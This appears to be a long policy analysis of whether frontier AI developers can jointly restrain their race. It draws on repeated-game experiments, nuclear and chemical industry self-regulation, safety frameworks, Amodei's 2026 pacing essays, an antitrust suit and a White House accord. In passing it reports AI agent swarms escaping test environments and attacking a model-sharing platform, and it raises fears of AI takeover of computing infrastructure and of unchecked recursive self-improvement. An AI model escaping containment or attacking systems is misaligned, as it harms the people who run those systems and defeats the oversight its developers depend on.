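*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 sets of experiments in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, known to the players, that served as the discount factor.

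The prospect of future interaction had a strong effect on cooperation, but mostly among experienced players. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a statistical model to the data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

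This weakens the hope that AI developers will learn to cooperate. People in the experiments could start again with a new partner after each game, but the developers may get only one game, and repetition made the least difference in the first game people played.

The grim-trigger condition was a useful guide to when people would not cooperate. By the seventh game, only 14 per cent of participants started by cooperating when the discount factor was too low to support cooperation, compared with 49 per cent when it was high enough. The latter share varied widely between experiments.

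Part of the reason is that the condition assumes each player is sure the other will follow grim trigger. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will either follow grim trigger or always release early. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.5, the developer should test only if it is certain that the rival follows grim trigger. The required probability falls to 50 per cent at a discount factor of 0.6, 20 per cent at 0.75 and 6 per cent at 0.9. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, and players need less trust in each other when they value future payoffs more.

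Cooperation was common only when it required very little trust. In one experiment with a seven-in-eight chance of another round, 86 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In another experiment with the same chance, but a far greater loss for anyone who cooperated with a defector, about a third of people cooperated at that point.

When the future mattered enough, altruism, patience and attitudes to risk didn't explain who cooperated. In one study, most players said they wanted to earn as many points as possible in the long run. This makes the results more relevant to companies than they would be if cooperation depended on kindness. People also became more forgiving when they saw only noisy signals of each other's choices, though in some of these experiments they struggled to keep cooperating.

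### Two rivals or five

Most of this evidence concerns pairs. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) compared laboratory markets with two to five firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Gordon's fishery with several owners has the same structure, so we can use it to calculate how patient the owners must be to stick to the best total of 30 boats under grim trigger.

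| Firms or owners | Discount factor needed | What happened in the laboratory markets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | Some collusion |
| 3 | 0.57 | Output usually near the non-cooperative level |
| 4 | 0.61 | No collusion |
| 5 | 0.64 | No collusion |

As the number of firms grows, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises only slightly, but collusion disappears. A likely reason is that a firm with one rival can punish that rival alone by raising its output, whereas a firm with four rivals would also hurt the three that kept their word.

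In most of the later experiments reviewed in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, smaller markets were more collusive. However, in several of them the players couldn't talk or punish one another. In the common-pool resource experiments of Ostrom and her colleagues, groups of eight cooperated well once they could talk. Five frontier developers are therefore probably too many to arrive at joint restraint without talking, as two might, but few enough to agree on it if they can talk.

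### What developers can see, and what they have to lose

Developers can see one another's releases, prices and published safety policies, and can learn something from job advertisements and data centre construction. They have a much harder time seeing a rival's training runs, its unreleased models or how thoroughly it tested the model it has just launched. An agreement about releases would therefore be easier to police than one about training.

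The harm done by rivals hiding their progress until deployment depends on the level of danger. If the danger is low, joint pacing fails however short the delay before rivals see each other's progress. At intermediate levels of danger, Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can survive up to a certain delay, beyond which a firm does better by racing ahead in secret. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm that raced ahead would risk its own profits. Inspecting unreleased models is therefore most valuable at intermediate levels of danger.

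Companies in the race also hire from the same pool of researchers, sell to many of the same customers and answer to the same regulators, all of whom may remember a broken promise. They may also share a reputation as an industry. These ties can sustain cooperation even when the race may end soon. When the chance of a final victory cut the discount factor to 0.45, joint testing failed by a small margin. It would be stable again if a developer that broke the agreement also lost other benefits worth 0.45 a period. Rival governments have fewer such ties, though they could lose trade.

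A developer's position in the race also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, as a tit-for-tat player would. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. The researchers looked for the effects of position and retaliation only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the findings need to be replicated, but they suggest that a losing developer may break an agreement even if its rivals have kept it.

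All these incentives weaken if developers believe, even mistakenly, that a decisive lead is close. A company that expects to outgrow its rivals, customers and regulators has little reason to protect its reputation with them. If it expects a rival to do so instead, it has little to gain from good behaviour that would be rewarded only later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves out this expectation, the one that would do most to undermine restraint, because in its model neither firm can win outright and profits continue until a disaster.

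When followers quickly catch up with each new model, developers have some reason to expect another round. But people who predict a decisive lead usually imagine a future system that speeds up its owner's research so much that nobody can catch up. Followers' success in catching up with weaker models doesn't rule that out. Developers will have more to threaten each other with if they agree on restraint while they still expect to need one another than if they wait until one of them thinks it is about to win.

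## Self-regulation by rival firms: nuclear power and chemicals

Companies that depend on one another can regulate themselves jointly, as well as threaten to retaliate. The American nuclear power and chemical industries each set up a programme to police their own members after a disaster at one company damaged the rest. The nuclear programme seems to have worked much better.

### How one company's accident harms its rivals

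In 2002 the management researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett wrote that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". Outsiders usually can't see how carefully a company runs its plants, so they treat one company's accident as a sign of what the others are like, and the accident harms those companies too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives the example of contaminated spinach, which reduced sales of all salad products. Governments may also penalise a whole industry. When the American government couldn't tell which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up.

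Suppose ten companies can each spend 3 a year on precautions that remove a 2 per cent yearly chance of an accident. An accident costs the company responsible 50 and each of the other nine 30. The precautions save the company that takes them only 1 a year on average, so a selfish company won't pay for them. But they also save each rival 0.6, so the total saving is 6.4 a year. If all ten took precautions, each would be 3.4 a year better off than if none did, but each would do better still by skipping its own.

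A shared reputation therefore creates a collective action problem, but it also gives every company a reason to help pay for inspecting the others. In this example, a penalty of more than 2 a year would be enough to deter a company from skipping precautions.

Barnett and King tested whether an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, using data on 735 companies with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. That month, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Over the next five years, the average loss per accident was about 1.1 per cent. It became negligible after the industry launched its self-regulation programme, Responsible Care.

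An industry can protect its reputation by changing what people think of its accidents instead of preventing them, but advertising can't restore a pasture or a fishery. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that this is one reason a trade association may be less effective than a fishing community.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident helped stop the whole American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. One industry leader said that each company licensed to run a reactor was now "a hostage" of every other. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and that leader became its first chairman. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first detailed account of what followed and judged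 the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. It reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks there, watching staff work and handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

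INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At a dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

The utilities also insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, which could see the grades and charged more for plants with poor ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none ever tried.

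The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could impose a much heavier penalty. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant shut. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other utilities could see that ignoring INPO might lead the NRC to intervene.

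*Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports figures that INPO's head gave the oil spill commission. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91 per cent and usually had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

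These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility belonged to it, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island. Better operation was also profitable, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. INPO may have helped utilities do what was already in their interest.

Two recent developments could weaken this arrangement. The first is a plan to reduce the NRC's own inspections. *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* (Camacho 2026), an article in E&E News, reports that the NRC's chair defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A less active NRC would be a weaker threat to a member that ignored INPO's advice. The second is that dozens of newcomers want to build reactors. Of nine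 companies in a government pilot programme for advanced designs, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, and an accident at any of the others could still damage INPO's members.

### Responsible Care before outside certification

The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a similar one in Canada. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent in ten years. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, said Bhopal had made companies realise that even the best performer would suffer if another company had an accident.

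Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. But the codes described procedures and left each company to set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, which had not expelled anyone for poor performance when King and Lenox wrote. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the leniency, because it often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

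King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using official reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

Large, well-known companies were especially likely to join, as Olson's theory would predict, because they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also especially likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that these companies could use membership as a "smoke screen", since outsiders couldn't tell a careful member from a careless one.

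Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical tests they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that method could estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. The programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had stayed out.

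Self-regulation may, however, have reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members. But after adjusting for the tendency of more dangerous companies to join, they estimated that membership had cut members' accidents by 69 per cent.

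That estimate is uncertain. It narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. The adjustment also assumes that companies whose pollution is mostly of the types they must cut by law have an extra reason to join but are no more or less prone to accidents. If the finding is right, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and legal costs, and workers want it too, whereas cutting pollution can require expensive new equipment and may bring the company little benefit.

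The share-price results also make more sense if the programme mainly changed opinions. Barnett and King found that after 1989 an accident did less damage to the rest of the industry if it happened at a member's plant. They think this was because members ran thousands of plant tours and explained their risks to local officials, though the study didn't measure this communication directly. Companies that stayed out benefited as much as those that joined. So Responsible Care provided a public good for the chemical industry, but there is no clear evidence that it did as much for people living near the plants.

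### Outside certification

King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can judge a company's performance and punish it. The association moved partly in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's head responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 all members had to obtain third-party certification.

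Two studies compared members with other companies before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

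Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. Outside inspectors may also have confirmed only that companies had the right procedures, which is unlikely to achieve much. INPO's teams also looked at results, such as how well safety systems worked and how much radiation workers received, and a bad grade had consequences.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) says that third parties audit nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities. It reports that since 2017 members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 per cent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent, as more facilities reported them. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures don't show what the audits contributed.

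### Which industry frontier AI resembles

| | Nuclear power under INPO | Chemicals before certification | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | Visits to every site every two years | Companies assessed themselves | Closer to chemicals: mostly self-assessment, with some voluntary outside testing |
| **Penalties from the industry** | Bad grades in front of other executives, and higher insurance costs | Little beyond embarrassment | Closer to chemicals |
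| **Outside authority** | A regulator that could close a plant | Pollution laws, but nobody outside enforced the codes | In between: some laws carry fines, but American developers need no licence |
| **Competition for customers** | Mostly none | Strong | Closer to chemicals |
| **Number of companies** | 26 utilities in 2011 | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were members | Closer to nuclear power |
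| **Blame for others' accidents** | Strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Bhopal | Uncertain |

The lack of competition between utilities helped INPO. When it began, most American utilities were the only electricity supplier in their area, so they couldn't win customers by spending less on safety, and they could let engineers from other utilities examine their plants and copy good ideas. An AI company would be reluctant to let a rival's researchers do the same, so AI would need independent inspectors. Inspectors as skilled as the people they were checking would probably be expensive to hire.

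Insurance would be harder to copy. The insurance linked to INPO covered damage to the utilities' own plants, and a utility whose reactor melts down loses an extremely valuable asset. An AI model could do great harm elsewhere without being damaged itself. An insurer could charge careless developers more only if they were liable for that harm, and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes.

Government pressure matters even where an industry has its own expert bodies. From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed this to differences in safety culture and regulation. In the United States, the body that wrote many of the industry's safety standards was also its chief lobbyist, and industry officials told the commission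 that the standards had become ones that almost any operator could easily meet. The chemical association had also begun as a way to protect its members from regulation. By contrast, INPO's head said that INPO could not legally advocate for nuclear power. AI companies could also separate safety oversight from lobbying without much difficulty.

Whether AI developers would police one another also depends on whom people blame for an accident. In the example with ten companies, suppose some customers leave the company responsible and move in equal numbers to the other nine. Precautions still cost 3 a year.

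| Business each rival gains from the accident | Total cost to the company responsible | Total cost to each rival | What precautions save the company each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| 10 | 140 | 20 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 230 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 410 | −10 | 8.2 |

As more customers switch, rivals have less reason to prevent the accident, and in the last row they profit from it. But the company has more reason to be careful, and it takes precautions without any policing once each rival stands to gain more than about 11. This incentive works only if customers find out who was responsible and the company expects to survive long enough to lose their business. The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else.

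Many AI customers can switch to another company's model fairly easily, so they may blame only the developer responsible for an accident. Legislators are more likely to respond with rules that bind every developer. The AI incidents of 2026 involved several companies' models, so they don't show how far blame spreads when only one company is at fault. Developers have the same reason to inspect one another that the utilities had after Three Mile Island if they expect one company's accident to bring strict limits on all of them, but much less reason if they expect it to bring them new customers.

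## Agreements between AI developers to restrain the race

AI developers have been making joint promises about safety since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several rival companies said they wanted to slow down. By early December they had not announced any agreement that limited how fast they could develop AI. The developers' promises differ in who can check them and in what a company loses by breaking one.

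### Promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have models tested before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights from theft, but nobody was given the job of checking that they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for public evidence that companies had kept these promises. Companies scored about 50 per cent on average overall and 17 per cent on protecting weights, although a company might protect its weights well without publishing how.

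At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made stricter commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But each company chose its own level, and several had not published a framework by the February 2025 deadline.

The frameworks also cover the case where rivals are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 warns that Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic promised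 in 2023 to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

These clauses are understandable, because a company that keeps strict safeguards while its rivals drop theirs may lose business without preventing much harm. But they allow one careless release to loosen every developer's rules. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance a year of making such a release, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, which limits the damage, but its safeguards could still fall to just above the rival's standard.

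A clause can also make one developer's restraint conditional on restraint by others. A Lawfare article quotes a market-leading developer as saying it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This position is sensible in an assurance game, but if every company takes it, none will slow down or pause first.

California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which is 1.4 million times the maximum fine. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

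### The employees' petition and Amodei's plan

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to the American government. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

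The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Among the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed the petition because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge could matter if the developers are in an assurance game. Employees can't commit their companies, but Anthropic endorsed the petition in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI went further and called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

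On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the world's computing infrastructure. The essay proposed three steps:

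1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

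Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they were. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

Other companies responded quickly. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was considering slowing down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

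The companies had strong reasons not to act on this agreement. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, made worse by the stock market. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell after the essay appeared. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

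### What embedded evaluators can do

Only the first of Amodei's steps could start without anyone else's consent. Anthropic committed to it at once and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator, and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees.

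Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine a company or shut it down.

That matters less in an assurance game, where inspection can be enough without penalties. The first step would therefore help most if the executives meant what they said in September. Their companies' responses would also show whether they did, since a company that wanted joint restraint would have little reason to refuse inspection other than the risk to its secrets.

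### The antitrust dispute

In the United States, an agreement to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among competitors to hold back their products is an obvious target. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

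On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and argue that the companies made their agreement in public. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

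The suit creates a problem for developers in an assurance game, who need to tell one another that they will hold back if the others do, because the plaintiffs treat such statements as an offer and its acceptance. Damages could also change the game. If two developers each get 3 from joint restraint and 1 from joint racing, expected damages of more than 2 each would make both prefer joint racing.

Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and said that anyone who wanted such an exception should ask Congress. But plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Companies that separately reach the same conclusion don't break the law, and one executive saying that a rival is right would be weak evidence of an agreement.

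The Trump administration has been unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that this was a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

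A limit on AI progress could act as a moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out, depending on whom it slows. A cap that applied only to the most capable models would bind the leaders first and help smaller companies catch up, whereas requiring expensive audits of every developer would make it harder for them to catch up. If all companies had to slow down equally, they would stay in their present order. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

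Smaller companies already had some reason for suspicion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government and the leading developers agreed in August on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but that the government kept it private, which annoyed smaller labs.

The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law discourages useful cooperation on safety, and it calls for clearer protection from policymakers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", but they too set out a way for companies to hold safety talks until the federal government acts. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who should set the limits, and less about whether companies may discuss safety. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't plan to challenge an arrangement,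 but that wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. Congress could block such suits and attach conditions, such as requiring companies to publish the agreement and have a government official attend their meetings.

### The White House accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

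None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord's audits resemble INPO's inspections of American nuclear plants in form, but INPO shares its grades with rival executives and the utilities' insurer, while the accord's auditors report to the board of the company they have audited. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules, so the threat of government action behind the accord is much weaker than the nuclear regulator's threat behind INPO.

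Nvidia's signature could have been more useful if the four layers had included a commitment to withhold chips from developers that ignored a common standard. Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, so it could in principle do this, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with non-members.

### The November essay and the race to the top

Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI:

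- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people
- pacing the frontier as a whole

Amodei added that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic also took first steps towards following the principles voluntarily.

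In the essay, Amodei says one company can influence the others without an agreement. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers leads others to copy it. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

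This mechanism is real and needs neither a waiver nor a treaty. But the essay's evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. The mechanism also suits some practices better than others. A researcher might well prefer a company with embedded evaluators, but few customers will choose a company because it delays its next model.

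Amodei also admits that while a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, considers this a bad tradeoff, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can also exert some influence from second place. Their disagreement depends on how much of the danger good safety practices can remove. Spreading these practices may justify some extra speed if they can remove nearly all of it, but not otherwise.

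### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards. Later that month, according to *Fortune*, it paused training for a second time after its agents escaped from a test environment again. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

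Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, first in the world in October, when only selected users could try it.

The number of releases is a poor measure of pace, because a company can release several versions of nearly the same model or make a large advance without releasing it. But these events don't look like the result of an agreement. OpenAI stopped when its own models misbehaved, and it had good reasons to do so whatever its rivals did. Evidence of a joint slowdown would be more convincing if a company with no recent failure also held back and let an outsider confirm it.

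The clearest joint action so far concerns a much narrower danger. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a statement about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. The *New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause this research. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

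Agreement was probably easier here because neither company loses many customers by keeping an attack secret. Google didn't join the statement, although its AI agents had found weaknesses in an older kind of encryption a month earlier. The statement is also weak evidence of whether the two companies could agree to delay something profitable.

### Scoring the arrangements

The next table compares the two main arrangements now in force with Ostrom's eight design principles for a lasting commons.

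| Design principle | Company safety frameworks | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: it is clear whose framework is whose, but developers without one can still compete | Partly: there are six known signatories, all American |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match duties to benefits | Partly: each company fits the rules to its own models, but careful companies may lose business to careless ones | Partly: companies can design their own controls, but careful ones get no reward |
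| Users can help change the rules | Partly: each company changes its own rules alone | Yes: the signatories meet to set standards |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Partly: companies mostly assess themselves, with some outside testing | Partly: auditors answer to the company they audit, but not to the other signatories |
| Graduated sanctions | Partly: California's fines depend on severity but stop at $1 million | No: there are no penalties |
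| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | No: California would have to go to court | No: nobody can rule on whether a company has complied |
| The state respects users' right to organise | Yes: governments encourage frameworks, and each company acts alone | Partly: the president signed it, but an agreement on pace could still be illegal |
| Several layers of organisation | Partly: state and European laws sit above the companies' rules | No: the controls apply to one company at a time |

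The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because the principles depend on one another. Monitoring is the best example. Ostrom's farmers obeyed the rules partly because they could see that their neighbours did, but an audit that only a company's own board reads cannot reassure its rivals. Publishing a short verdict on each company's compliance would reassure them without revealing the company's secrets.

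Satisfying one of Ostrom's principles does not always benefit the public. The companies are free to write their own rules, as one of her principles requires, but people outside the companies would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe and have no vote at the signatories' meetings. Amodei's five principles would give those people some influence through Congress, and a law could add the missing penalties.

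### China and open-weight developers

Boundaries would be the hardest weakness to repair, because an American law can't bind a developer in China. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments. But three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had ruled out cooperation on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments had taken at least one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

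American companies are divided over open-weight models. In July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, organised a letter supporting open weights that Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign. It denies ever advocating a ban, as Willison notes, but wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's better model.

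To see why followers matter so much, suppose they are six months behind the leaders, who then decide to advance at half speed.

| Followers' speed | Months until they catch up | Delay the leaders have gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 24 | 12 months |
| Half speed | Never | No limit |

If the followers don't slow down at all, the leaders can gain only as much delay as the length of their lead, however gradually they slow down. A six-month lead would not give them the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

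However, followers may slow down even if they don't agree to. Those that rely on distillation learn partly from the leaders, so they have less to copy when the leaders slow down. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which would slow developers there directly. This is his main reply to people who say that restraint would let China take the lead, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

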